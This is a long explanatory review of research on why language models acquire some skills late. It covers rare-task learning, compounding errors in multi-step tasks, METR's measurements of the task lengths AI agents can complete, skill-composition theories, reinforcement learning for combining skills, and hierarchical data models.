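Huang and colleagues plotted each model's loss on the comparison task against its loss on ordinary text. When the task came up 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes followed roughly the same curve, and the larger ones needed less text to move along it. At one example per batch, the smaller models left that curve one after another, and their task loss levelled off at different values. At that frequency, larger models also reached a lower task loss for the same amount of compute. This suggests that, at least for tasks like comparison, larger models need less data to learn moderately rare tasks, and that size determines whether a model learns very rare ones. The evidence that small models would never learn the very rare tasks is weaker, because their loss might start falling again in a run longer than 50,000 steps.

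The spacing of examples mattered in the language models too. The researchers inserted 1 example every batch, 10 every ten batches, and so on up to 100 every hundred batches. The loss on the task was almost the same for short gaps but higher for long ones.

They also looked inside the models for signs of the tasks. To apply the comparison rule, a model needs some internal record of the order of the 100 words. In a model that had clearly learned the task, they found this record in the first layer, along a single direction in the model's internal numbers. Replacing the value along that direction with the value from another example changed the model's answer as expected 96% of the time, so the model was using the record. For modular addition, they counted wave-like patterns that earlier work had found in networks that do such sums. Larger models and models that had seen the task more often had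 more of these patterns, and models with the patterns did well on the test.

Finally, they measured interference directly. They inserted 100 comparison examples every 100 batches. For the first-layer neurons most involved in the task, they compared the direction of the actual update with that of the update that would best improve the task. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. On batches with comparison examples, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million-parameter model, and it returned to about zero afterwards.

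They also isolated the part of the update that came from ordinary text. In the 1-billion-parameter model, its similarity to the task direction was 0.00008 ± 0.02, so ordinary text had little effect on the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, it was 0.10 ± 0.09. That average is positive, so ordinary text was not consistently pushing the small model away from the task. The better evidence for interference is that the similarity varied several times more in the small model, which would obscure the occasional signal from the task.

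### How far the results reach

In the language-model experiments, Huang and colleagues controlled only frequency, because they found complexity hard to define for a natural task. The evidence that small models drop complex tasks as well as rare ones therefore comes from the regression setting, where complexity means the number of independent features. When they compared internal features across models of different sizes, they set the frequency at 2.4 × 10^−6 for the comparison task and 7.8 × 10^−3 for modular addition, over 3,000 times higher. This suggests that addition needs far more examples, but the tasks differ in many ways, so complexity may not be the reason. Nearly all the models had the same number of layers, so the experiments do not test whether long calculations need a deeper network.

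Another open question is whether language models keep some features and drop others. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. With weak overlap, their simplified model stored only the most common features, much as in the regression setting. With strong overlap, it stored every feature imprecisely, and its loss fell in inverse proportion to width for a wide range of feature frequencies. Four families of open language models matched the strong case. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, the loss in these models fell as width increased, with an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1.

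On this account, a small model has an imprecise version of a rare skill, and extra width makes all skills more precise at once. The gap of 0.20 between the two models would then be spread over much of the data. This is hard to reconcile with the injected comparison task, where the smaller models left the common path only when the task was very rare. But the two groups measured different things. Liu, Liu and Gore studied how models store individual tokens in the output layer, and a model may represent every token and still lack a rule for comparing them.

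Other work supports the idea that models forget what they rarely see. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) finds that, in the later OLMo 2 models, further training overwrites most of the trace left by a single copy of a document. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that a model trained close to its capacity cannot absorb new information without overwriting old knowledge. However, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, found that conflicting updates caused the Pythia models to forget passages they had memorised through repetition, but did not report this for rare passages. Memorising a passage word for word is also different from learning a rule.

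It is also unclear whether size itself prevents forgetting. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) reports that when Pythia models continued training on Korean text, forgetting was about 0.1 in units of loss for the largest models, far less than for the small ones. But every model trained on the same amount of new text, so the large models received much less of it per parameter. When the new text was increased from 40 million to 160 million tokens, forgetting rose from 0.238 to 0.305 in the model with 6.9 billion parameters and from 0.044 to 0.076 in the one with 12 billion.

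The same problem affects the comparison between OLMo sizes. A full run used about 7,300 tokens per parameter for the 20-million-parameter model and about 45 for the 4-billion-parameter model. A large model trained on as many tokens per parameter as the small one might also start to forget rare tasks, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study language models trained that far.

Some of the small models' disadvantage may come from the order of the training data. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained small image classifiers on randomly labelled pictures and then on a real task. These classifiers ended up worse than ones that had started with the real task, even though they were large enough to learn it, and the effect nearly disappeared in large networks. Language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters also predicted English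 worse if the first half of their training was on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. That result is harder to interpret because the models that started with English also saw much more of it, though Harwani and Zheng say learning had mostly levelled off by the end of each half. Mixing some of the later English text into the whole run recovered part of the difference, so a better training method can replace some of the extra size.

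### More examples or a larger model

Huang and colleagues suggest that raising the frequency of a skill in the training data might teach it more efficiently than enlarging the model. Small and large models learned the comparison task along much the same path once it came up ten times per batch instead of once, which fits this suggestion. Modular addition fits less well, because the smaller models did not grok it even at the highest frequency tested.

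In the worked example, doubling the rare task's share of the training data from 10% to 20% raises its utility to 0.20. The utility of the common task's third feature falls to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the network of width 3 learns the rare task instead of that feature, and its error on the common task rises from 0.1 to 0.3. When a model has no spare capacity, each skill added this way displaces another. The developer must also know which skill is missing and have more examples of it. A program can generate any number of sums, but examples are much harder to supply for the thousands of rare skills that nobody has listed. A larger model can learn some of those skills without anyone having to identify them.

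## Composition as a chain of steps that must all succeed

Errors that compound along a chain can make a task late even when the model already has every skill that the task requires. Suppose a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, a mistake at one step does not affect the chances at the next, and the model never repairs a mistake. It then completes a task of k steps with probability

(1 − ε)^k

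With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing every step falls to half at about 69 steps. With an error rate of 0.5%, it falls to half at about 138 steps. For a small error rate ε, the halfway length is about 0.69/ε, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task that the model completes half the time.

The formula does not include the frequency of the whole task. The model will complete a 100-step task that never appears in the training text if the steps are common and reliable enough. More examples of the whole task help only if they make the steps more reliable.

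### Why long tasks look late and sudden

Suppose that each new model in a series makes half as many mistakes per step as the one before. (The rate of progress is invented.) The formula gives these success rates:

| Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | about 0 |
| 2.5% | 78% | 8% | about 0 |
| 1.25% | 88% | 28% | 0.0003% |
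| 0.625% | 94% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 0.3125% | 97% | 73% | 4% |

Someone who tested only the 100-step task would see two models fail almost every time, then the success rate climb from 8% to 53% over the next three. Single-step reliability rose only from 97.5% to 99.4% over those three models. The success rate on the 1,000-step task will rise in the same way a little over three models later.

Models therefore master longer chains later, but not more suddenly. To go from 10% to 90% success, a model must cut its error per step by a factor of about 22, whether the chain has 100 steps or 1,000. If each new model halves the error per step, this takes four or five models. Because errors compound, models fail for a long stretch and then improve fairly quickly, but not abruptly.

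### The dispute over all-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that accuracy jumps because it marks each answer only right or wrong, while the underlying quantity improves gradually. It also argues that a finer score, such as the number of tokens one would have to change to correct the answer, rises smoothly as models grow. Nayak and Varshney (2024) summarise this argument in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*.

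If a model adding two numbers gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 80% per digit it gets 33% of answers right, at 90% it gets 59%, and at 99% it gets 95%. A score that counts correct digits would show steady progress from the start.

Both scores describe the same model correctly. Someone who needs the sum needs all five digits, so for them the ability does arrive late, but counting correct digits gives earlier warning of it. The difference between the two scores explains much of why skills seem to appear suddenly, though long tasks remain just as hard.

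Nayak and Varshney accept the argument about scores but reply that an underlying ability, such as combining several skills, may still have a true threshold in model size. Their threshold comes from a mathematical model, not from measurements. The sudden drops that Wang and colleagues found in the loss on single tokens are better evidence, because that loss is a smooth score with no cutoff between right and wrong. Finer scoring also would not smooth out progress on Michaud and colleagues' odd-or-even task, because the task has no partial success to count.

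On the other side, Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, wrote that researchers now generally accept that performance on most tasks improves gradually as models and data grow, and they preferred the term "slow emergence". Both positions can be right if late skills have different causes. Partial credit should show progress long before the first complete success when errors multiply along a chain, but it may show nothing when a model cannot learn a skill until it has others.

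### A constant failure rate in AI agents

The formula matters most for AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by running programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next. METR, a research organisation, tested agents on 170 tasks, most of them in software, and measured each task's length by how long skilled people needed to do it. Agents succeeded less often on longer tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that people needed about 59 minutes to do.

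Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of T minutes is then

0.5^(T/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the chain formula with a minute in place of a step. A half-life of 59 minutes corresponds to a failure rate of about 1.2% per minute. Ord pointed out that nobody has to decide what counts as a step, because a 60-minute task is as hard as six 10-minute tasks in a row.

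The formula also predicts how long a task an agent can complete at higher success rates. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times its half-life, or about 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes. For 99% success, the predicted length is 1/69 of the half-life, or 51 seconds. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long.

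Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable parameter. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents were not good at recovering from mistakes. He did not compare the fits formally, but said that someone should.

There were already signs that the failure rate was not constant. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeed 50% of the time, while a constant rate implies a ratio of about three. People also did better on long tasks than a constant rate would allow. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate there was above 20%.

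### Mistakes that agents repair, and tasks of unequal difficulty

One reason success might fall more slowly is that a person or an agent can notice and correct mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps and corrects nine in ten, its rate of uncorrected mistakes is 0.1%, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to about 690. Better checking can therefore lengthen the tasks an agent can do as much as a tenfold reduction in the mistakes it makes. When METR compared failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent and a newer model, it found the newer one much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them.

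Checking can also introduce errors, because asking models to reconsider can make them abandon correct answers (*The Ineliminable Anchor*, 2026). If the agent above repairs nine in ten mistakes but also spoils one correct step in 200, its effective error rate is about 0.6%, and the halfway length is only about 116 steps. The same paper cites experiments in which early mistakes raised the error rate at later steps in models that answered directly. The accuracy of Qwen3, an open model, stayed relatively stable over 100 turns when it wrote out its reasoning first. The chain formula assumes that mistakes are independent, so it would overestimate the success rate of the models that answered directly.

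Even without repair, success can decline just as slowly if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks have an error rate of 0.1% per step and the other half have 10%. At 10 steps, the average success rate is 67%. If every task had the same error rate, success at 40 steps would be 0.67^4, or 20%. It is actually 49%, because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by then but few of the easy ones have. The failure rate per step seems to fall as tasks get longer, although it is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote.

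In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, which can be written as

0.5^((T/h)^s)

If s = 1, the failure rate is constant, and if s is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of s were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. At twice its half-life, an agent with s = 0.6 succeeds 35% of the time, compared with 25% at a constant failure rate. But it does worse on short tasks. With a half-life of 59 minutes, the longest task it can complete 99% of the time is about 3 seconds long, compared with 51 seconds at a constant failure rate. Ord added that this curve and METR's fit almost equally well but differ twentyfold in their predictions for 99% success, so nobody knows how long a task an agent can do that reliably.

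That revision may have gone too far. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length cannot show that the failure rate falls over the course of a task. Many such curves, including METR's when they are shallow enough, can arise from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant or even rising failure rate.

Running the same task more than once helps show whether tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of some length, two runs of one task will both succeed a quarter of the time if all the tasks are equally hard, but half the time if half the tasks are easy for the agent and half are hopeless. Zhao shows that, if each task has a constant failure rate, two runs of a task both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. If both runs succeed more often than the longer task does, the failure rate is not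 constant and must rise over at least part of the task.

Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, the test ruled out a constant or falling rate for all five of the strongest models. In the newer release, it did so for nine of ten strong models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

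The test assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and METR's data cannot confirm either assumption. Even a rising rate could mean either that mistakes accumulate within a task or that longer tasks are harder for an agent per minute of human time. Separating these explanations would require testing the same task at several lengths. Until then, multiplied errors are a reasonable rough model of long tasks, but the fit to METR's data does not establish that they cause the failures.

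### Arora and Goyal's theory of combined skills

The chain formula takes the reliability of the steps as given. Arora and Goyal tried to derive competence at skills and combinations of skills from the scaling law for loss.

One theory models language as a large collection of short texts, each of which requires several skills. To understand a sentence in which councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", a reader has to work out whom "they" refers to, follow the causal link and know something about councils and demonstrations. A diagram of the theory has skills on one side, texts on the other and a line from each text to every skill it requires. The theory can be used without listing what the skills are.

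A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on multiple-choice questions about texts that require the skill. Arora and Goyal assume that the share of texts with mistakes on these questions tracks the model's excess loss, the amount by which its loss exceeds an ideal predictor's.

Competence need not improve by a similar amount at every skill, because the mistakes might all fall on texts that use the same few skills. Arora and Goyal prove that most skills improve even if the mistakes fall in the worst possible places. The proof assumes that the lines in the diagram are random, so that each text uses a random set of skills. Few texts then consist mainly of skills from any one group, so the mistakes cannot all fall on that group.

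Let θ be the share of texts with a mistake, m the number of skills per text, and α the size of a group of skills as a share of all skills. Let q be the share of the lines from mistaken texts that lead to that group. With a very large number of texts, no group of size α can have a q for which

m × θ × D(q, α) > H(θ)

H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ) measures how many ways there are to choose the mistaken texts. D(q, α) = q log(q/α) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − α)) measures how unlikely it is that a share q of random lines would lead to a share α of the skills. When this improbability outweighs the number of choices, no choice of mistaken texts will have a share q of its lines leading to a share α of the skills.

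Suppose each text requires eight skills and 10% of texts contain a mistake. Any group of 20% of the skills can then account for at most about 61% of the skill uses in mistaken texts, so at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most 31%. That limit drops to 16% if 5% of texts contain a mistake, and to 9% if 2.5% do. These limits are worst cases, and a real model could do much better. With only two skills per text and mistakes in 10% of texts, the theorem guarantees nothing.

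Arora and Goyal extend the result to pairs of skills by joining the texts two at a time. A joined text contains sixteen random skills, or eight random pairs, and counts as mistaken if either half contains a mistake. If 5% of the original texts contain a mistake, at most 10% of the joined texts do. The calculation is then the same as the one for single skills when 10% of texts were mistaken, so at least 80% of pairs have an error rate of at most 31%. Reducing the share of mistaken texts from 10% to 5% therefore gives the model the same guarantee for pairs that it had for single skills.

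The same argument works for sets of any size t, with a loss t times lower. Under the scaling law that Arora and Goyal used, a tenfold increase in both model size and data roughly halves the excess loss. Competence at single skills then extends to pairs after one such increase, to sets of four after two, and to sets of eight after three. Each increase takes a hundred times more compute, but this is still far less than a model would need if it had to see every combination. With 10,000 skills there are about 10^27 possible sets of eight, and a training run on ten trillion tokens could contain hardly any of them.

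The halving rule is close to the one in the chain formula, where halving the error per step doubles the length of the chain. Both rules hold because a whole is wrong if any part is wrong, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the chances for the parts. The theorem covers texts that need many skills at once, and two of those skills can come from unrelated halves of a glued text. It does not specifically cover tasks in which each step uses the result of the last.

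The result depends on skills mixing at random. Suppose instead that 5% of skills belong to a specialised subject and appear only together, in 5% of texts. A model could get all of those texts wrong and have no competence at any of those skills, while making no other mistakes. If each text combined eight skills chosen at random, mistakes in 5% of texts could not raise the average error on those skills above about 38%.

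Real text lies in between, since grammar appears in nearly everything while the methods of a narrow technical subject mostly appear together. Arora and Goyal allow for several clusters of text, such as news and mathematics, but say they cannot predict how fast the loss falls within each. Their theory is therefore weakest for specialised skills, which are also the ones rarity would delay. The Quantization Model makes the opposite simplification by assuming that each prediction uses one skill.

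### A threshold for combining skills

In Arora and Goyal's theory, the number of skills that a model can combine grows gradually. Nayak and Varshney changed the theory's diagram so that the ability to combine skills appears at a threshold. In their version, a model learns concepts from texts and builds skills from those concepts. The skills are arranged in levels, with more advanced skills requiring simpler ones. Two skills at the same level become linked when the model has seen enough texts that connect them, and the model can combine any skills that are linked, directly or through other skills.

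A model does not need to see most pairs of skills together to be able to combine them. A set of 10,000 skills has about 50 million pairs. If links form at random, a standard result about random networks is that a large connected group starts to form after about 5,000 links, when each skill has one link on average, and nearly all the skills are connected after about 46,000. A modest increase in training text around that point could take a model from combining a few pairs to combining almost anything. Nayak and Varshney also expect plateaus, because a task may require skills from several levels that become linked at different scales.

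This depends on the strong assumption that a model that can combine A with B and B with C can also combine A with C. A model that has seen many texts joining French with cookery and cookery with chemistry might well be able to discuss chemistry in French. The rule is less clearly true when one skill has to operate on the output of another. The links also have to be spread fairly randomly, as in Arora and Goyal's theory, or the skills will form disconnected groups.

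In an informal test, Arora and Goyal asked a chatbot to write a couple of lines that showed pronoun resolution, simple logical reasoning, simple physics and sentiment. It wrote about a man watching a sunset and explained that his calm at the sight was an example of logical reasoning, though it is a weak one. They found that the chatbot did worse when the list included harder or less common skills.

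Skill-Mix, a benchmark by Yu and colleagues, tests whether a model can write a short text that shows several skills drawn at random from a list. A list of 100 skills has about 75 million sets of five, so a model can't easily rely on having seen each combination. Because the random draw matches the theory's main assumption, Skill-Mix cannot test whether that assumption is true of ordinary text. It also measures how many skills a model can use side by side, not how long a chain of dependent steps it can follow.

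### Using reinforcement learning to teach models to combine skills

If a model has every component skill and combining them adds no difficulty, its success rate on a combined task should be the product of its success rates on the parts. Recent reinforcement learning experiments test this prediction. Reinforcement learning usually follows training on ordinary text. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and updates to the model make successful attempts more likely.

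Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used invented functions on strings of letters, so they could not have been in the model's earlier training data. In a made-up example, one function doubles every letter and another reverses the string, so applying the first and then the second to "cab" gives "bbaacc". The researchers first taught the model the single functions by ordinary next-token training, then trained it by reinforcement learning.

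In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the result depended on the problems used in the second stage. When the model trained only on single functions, it became very good at them but could not combine them. Training on combinations of two functions taught it to combine functions in ways it had not practised, including chains of more than two. This ability also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic skills. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

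*OMEGA* (2025) gives similar evidence from mathematics. Reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised models' accuracy above 69% on each skill, but the models almost always failed on problems that needed two of the skills together. If the two accuracies had multiplied, a model at 69% on each skill would have solved nearly half of those problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough to solve combined tasks.

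The most detailed study, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), uses the number game Countdown. Each puzzle gives a few numbers and a target, which the player must reach by using each number once and combining them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The usual ways of generating these puzzles make patterns of addition and subtraction much more common than patterns with division, which would make it hard to separate the effect of rarity from that of structure. Park, Kaur and Arora therefore generated every pattern about equally often.

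Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained on puzzles with three and four numbers and then tested on longer ones. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the models solved 94% to 98% of four-number puzzles at least once, 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles. All the models did far better on five numbers than before the training, but size made little difference. On six numbers, the share solved by the 7-billion-parameter model was only four percentage points higher than the smallest model's.

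Another run left out every puzzle with the pattern A ÷ B + C and all its longer versions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use these patterns anyway, starting with the shortest. Before reinforcement learning, it could already write expressions of this kind but almost never used them on the right puzzles. It had to learn when to use the pattern rather than the operations in it.

Park and colleagues also found that the number of steps does not determine how hard a combination is. Every puzzle with four numbers takes three operations, so the chain formula predicts the same success rate for all patterns that use equally reliable operations. But balanced patterns, which join two small sub-problems, were the easiest, and patterns with a long calculation on the right were usually the hardest. For example, the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8 make 24 as 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A model that writes from left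 to right must commit to dividing 8 before it has calculated the divisor.

When the smallest model's answer used division as the main operation, it was right 88% of the time for balanced patterns, 77% for patterns with the long part on the left, and 61% for patterns with the long part on the right. The largest model scored 91%, 83% and 80%, so size helped most with the hardest structure. In a comparison run with supervised training, where the model imitates worked solutions, it learned in a different order, so the order seems to depend on the training method as well as the puzzles.

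Park and colleagues looked for the same effect in an existing theorem-proving model. The share of proofs with the long part last was 29% after reinforcement learning, compared with 35% in the model's earlier training data. This fits their explanation, but it is weak evidence because they did not control how the model was trained.

A model may improve on combined tasks because it has become better at the individual steps, not at combining them. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports results for models trained on chains of two problems and tested on chains of three. Accuracy rose from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. If the three problems were equally hard and independent, an increase from about 74% to 89% on each problem would be enough to produce the smaller model's gain. The training also improved scores on ordinary tests, so better accuracy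 on single problems could explain some of the gain.

Results conflict on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model already had the separate skills needed for a set of algebra problems. If its earlier supervised training included a few two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended its ability to problems with three to five parts. Without them, reinforcement learning brought no improvement. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

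The length of the practice problems might explain part of the difference. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from, and Yuan and colleagues' model could start with chains of two. A model that gets each part of a chain right 30% of the time will solve 9% of two-part problems but only 0.2% of five-part problems. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both set-ups on the same problems.

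*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* offers another account, using string tasks like those of Yuan and colleagues. Worked solutions nearly always show the same skills in the same order, so a model can imitate them without learning the skills as separate parts. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts vary, which breaks up those fixed sequences. Random mixing of skills plays a similar role in Arora and Goyal's theory, and the experiment suggests that developers may have to create this mixing during training when ordinary examples lack it.

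The chain formula (1 − ε)^k often overestimates the success rate of a model that has only learned the separate steps, because the model must also choose the steps and pass results between them. A model can lack this skill even when every step is reliable, and making the steps more reliable will not help it much until it learns to combine them.

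## Composition as a stack of prerequisites

The chain formula describes a model that can already do every step of a task. When some of the steps are prerequisites, the model learns almost nothing from examples of the whole task until it has learned those steps. How long this delay lasts depends mostly on whether learning a single step lowers the loss by itself.

### Sparse parity

In sparse parity, the odd-or-even task that Michaud and colleagues used for their artificial skills, learning a part does not lower the loss at all. The input is a string of n random bits, each +1 or −1. The answer is the product of k of these bits, and the learner has to find which k bits matter. For example, if n is 50 and the hidden bits are the 3rd, 17th and 41st, the answer is x3 × x17 × x41.

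A learner that answers x3 × x17 is right half the time, and so is one that answers x3 × x17 × x20. Every set of bits except the correct one gives 50% accuracy, so the learner can't tell from accuracy whether a guess is close.

There are 19,600 sets of three bits to choose from and 230,300 sets of four. In principle the learner needs very little data, because each example rules out about half of the wrong sets, and 20 examples nearly always leave only the right one. Finding that set is the hard part. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explain that when the answers contain some noise, gradient training needs a number of computational steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k, so each extra hidden bit multiplies the number of steps.

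Barak and colleagues trained fifteen kinds of network on strings of 10 to 30 bits with two to four hidden bits. With a suitable learning rate, every kind solved every version within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. In most cases, the error stayed near chance level for a long time and then fell quickly.

During the long plateau, training gradually amplifies a small difference in the gradient for the hidden bits. Barak and colleagues showed that this difference is present from the very start, but the error does not change until the difference is large. The evidence is against the plateau being a blind search that eventually gets lucky. A blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, and none of a million runs did. The time a network needed also depended mainly on its random starting parameters and hardly at all on which examples it received.

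A product of four bits has the structure of a deep skill because it can be computed one multiplication at a time. If x3 and x17 are two of the four bits, a network that learned to multiply them would have completed one of the steps. But its loss would be no lower, so nothing in training favours that step over thousands of useless ones.

### Staircases and leaps

The same problem becomes much easier if the answer also depends on the intermediate products. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, studied functions in which each complicated term extends a simpler one, and proved that a broad class of deep networks can learn them efficiently with a layer-by-layer training method. Their later work compares two targets that depend on the same four hidden bits out of d:

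z1z2z3z4

z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3 + z1z2z3z4

According to *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023), a network needs about d^3 training steps to learn the first target and about d steps to learn the second. If d = 100, and ignoring constant factors, that is a million steps for the first and a hundred for the second.

Learning each target is like a search. For the first, the learner has to find the right set of four bits among 3.9 million possible sets. For the second, z1 is correlated with the answer on its own, so the learner can find it by checking the 100 bits one at a time. Once it has z1, it can find z2 in the same way through the term z1z2, and then z3 and z4, for a total of four short searches.

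Gradient training does not search through sets, but its signal weakens as the number of hidden bits grows, which leads to the same result. At the start of training, the correlation between the gradient and a product of k hidden bits is about d^(−(k−1)/2). This is about 1 for a single bit and about 0.001 for four bits with d = 100. Detecting an average that small among random fluctuations takes roughly 1/0.001², or a million, examples.

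Abbe and colleagues measure a target's difficulty by its leap, which is the largest number of new bits any term adds when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. In z1 + z1z2z3 + z2z3z4z5z6z7, the terms add one, two and four new bits, so the leap is 4. The full staircase above has a leap of 1, and z1z2z3z4 by itself has a leap of 4. Learning a target with leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps, or about d steps if L is 1.

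A few well-placed intermediate terms can therefore make a large product much faster to learn. Adding only z1z2 to the target z1z2z3z4 lowers the leap from 4 to 2 and the number of steps from d^3 to d. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with d = 100 on a sum of four products, of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each of which extended the one before. The error fell in four drops with plateaus between them. By their formula, the product of 14 bits alone would take about 10^26 steps, but the network learned it because no term added more than five new bits.

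The formula is a conjecture for networks in general. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for two-layer networks, a particular training procedure and a class of functions of normally distributed inputs. The formula assumes that the input bits are independent and that the network uses each example only once. They expect reusing examples to lower the data requirement.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of prerequisites more directly. The researchers trained a small network to compute three parities of a 32-bit string at once: bits 1 and 2, bits 3 and 4, and bits 1 to 4 together. The network learned the two short parities first and the long one immediately afterwards. When the researchers replaced the long parity with one on bits 5 to 8, the network took much longer to learn it. In both runs, all three tasks were equally common and the long one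 involved four bits. The only difference was whether the network had already learned the long parity's parts from the other two tasks.

### How data requirements grow with depth

Most text lies between these extremes. The parts of a sentence usually hint at its meaning, but the hint becomes weaker as more layers of structure separate the two. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) proposed an artificial task, the Random Hierarchy Model, for which we can calculate how much weaker the hint becomes.

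Each example starts from a label, which is one of v symbols. A rule replaces the label with a short group of symbols from the level below, say two, and further rules replace each of those symbols in the same way, for L levels in total. Each symbol has m equally likely rules, chosen at random when the task is set up and then fixed. With two levels, the label A might become QT, Q might become "dk" or "wz", and T might become "pr", so one possible string for A is "dkpr". The network receives only the string and must predict the label.

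To do this efficiently, the network must learn that "dk" and "wz" are interchangeable because both stand for Q. It can learn this only from how often each pair appears with each label. Pairs that stand for the same symbol appear with every label in the same proportions, while pairs that stand for different symbols generally do not. The network can group the pairs once it has enough examples to measure these proportions.

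The number of examples follows from comparing the size of the differences with the size of the sampling noise:

- For one label and one position in the string, there are m^L equally likely routes down the hierarchy, one choice of rule at each level. They end in m × v possible pairs, so an average pair gets m^L/(mv) routes.
- Because the rules are random, the number of routes varies from pair to pair by about its square root. The relative size of the difference is therefore 1/√(m^L/(mv)).
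- Among P training examples, about P/(v × mv) have a given label and a given pair. This count also varies by about its square root, so the relative noise is 1/√(P/(v × mv)).

The differences become visible when the noise falls to their size, which happens when P/(v × mv) = m^L/(mv). The data requirement is therefore

P = v × m^L

With v = m = 25 and three levels, each label has 25 routes to an average pair, give or take 5, so the differences between labels are about 20%. To measure them, the network needs about 25 examples of each label with each pair, or about 390,000 examples in all. A fourth level reduces the differences to 4% and multiplies the number of examples needed by 25.

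| Levels | Length of string | Possible strings | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 390,625 | 15,625 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.5 × 10^11 | 390,625 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 9,765,625 |

The network needs more examples of each pair as the hierarchy deepens because each additional level makes the pair a weaker clue to the label. Rarity of the parts cannot explain this growth, since any given pair appears at a given position in one string out of 625 whether the hierarchy has two levels or four.

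Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on deep networks, counting a task as learned when the error fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. The number of training strings needed closely matched v × m^L for several values of v, m and L. Two-layer networks and deep networks trained in a way that kept them from forming new internal features needed far more, a sizeable share of all possible strings. The researchers then rearranged the rules so that no pair carried any information about the label. Even deep networks trained on more than 90% of all possible strings then did little better than guessing, especially with larger sets of symbols. In the simplest version of this altered task, with two symbols and two rules per symbol, the label is the parity of the whole string.

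The levels depend on one another, but in the experiments the network learned them all at about the same amount of data, and the error fell in a single S-shaped drop. Grouping the lowest pairs needs the most data. Once the network has done that, it can treat each pair as a single symbol. The remaining task has one level fewer and needs 1/25 as much data, so the network already has enough to learn it.

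Cagnetta and colleagues explain in their 2025 work on learning curves that predicting the next token works differently. The last token in a string is closely related to its neighbours and more distantly related to earlier tokens. After learning only the lowest rules, the network can use the nearest tokens to lower its loss a little. It then learns each higher level in a separate step, and each step needs about m² times as much data as the one before. Language models are trained to predict the next token, so on this account learning each level of the hierarchy in their text should lower their loss somewhat.

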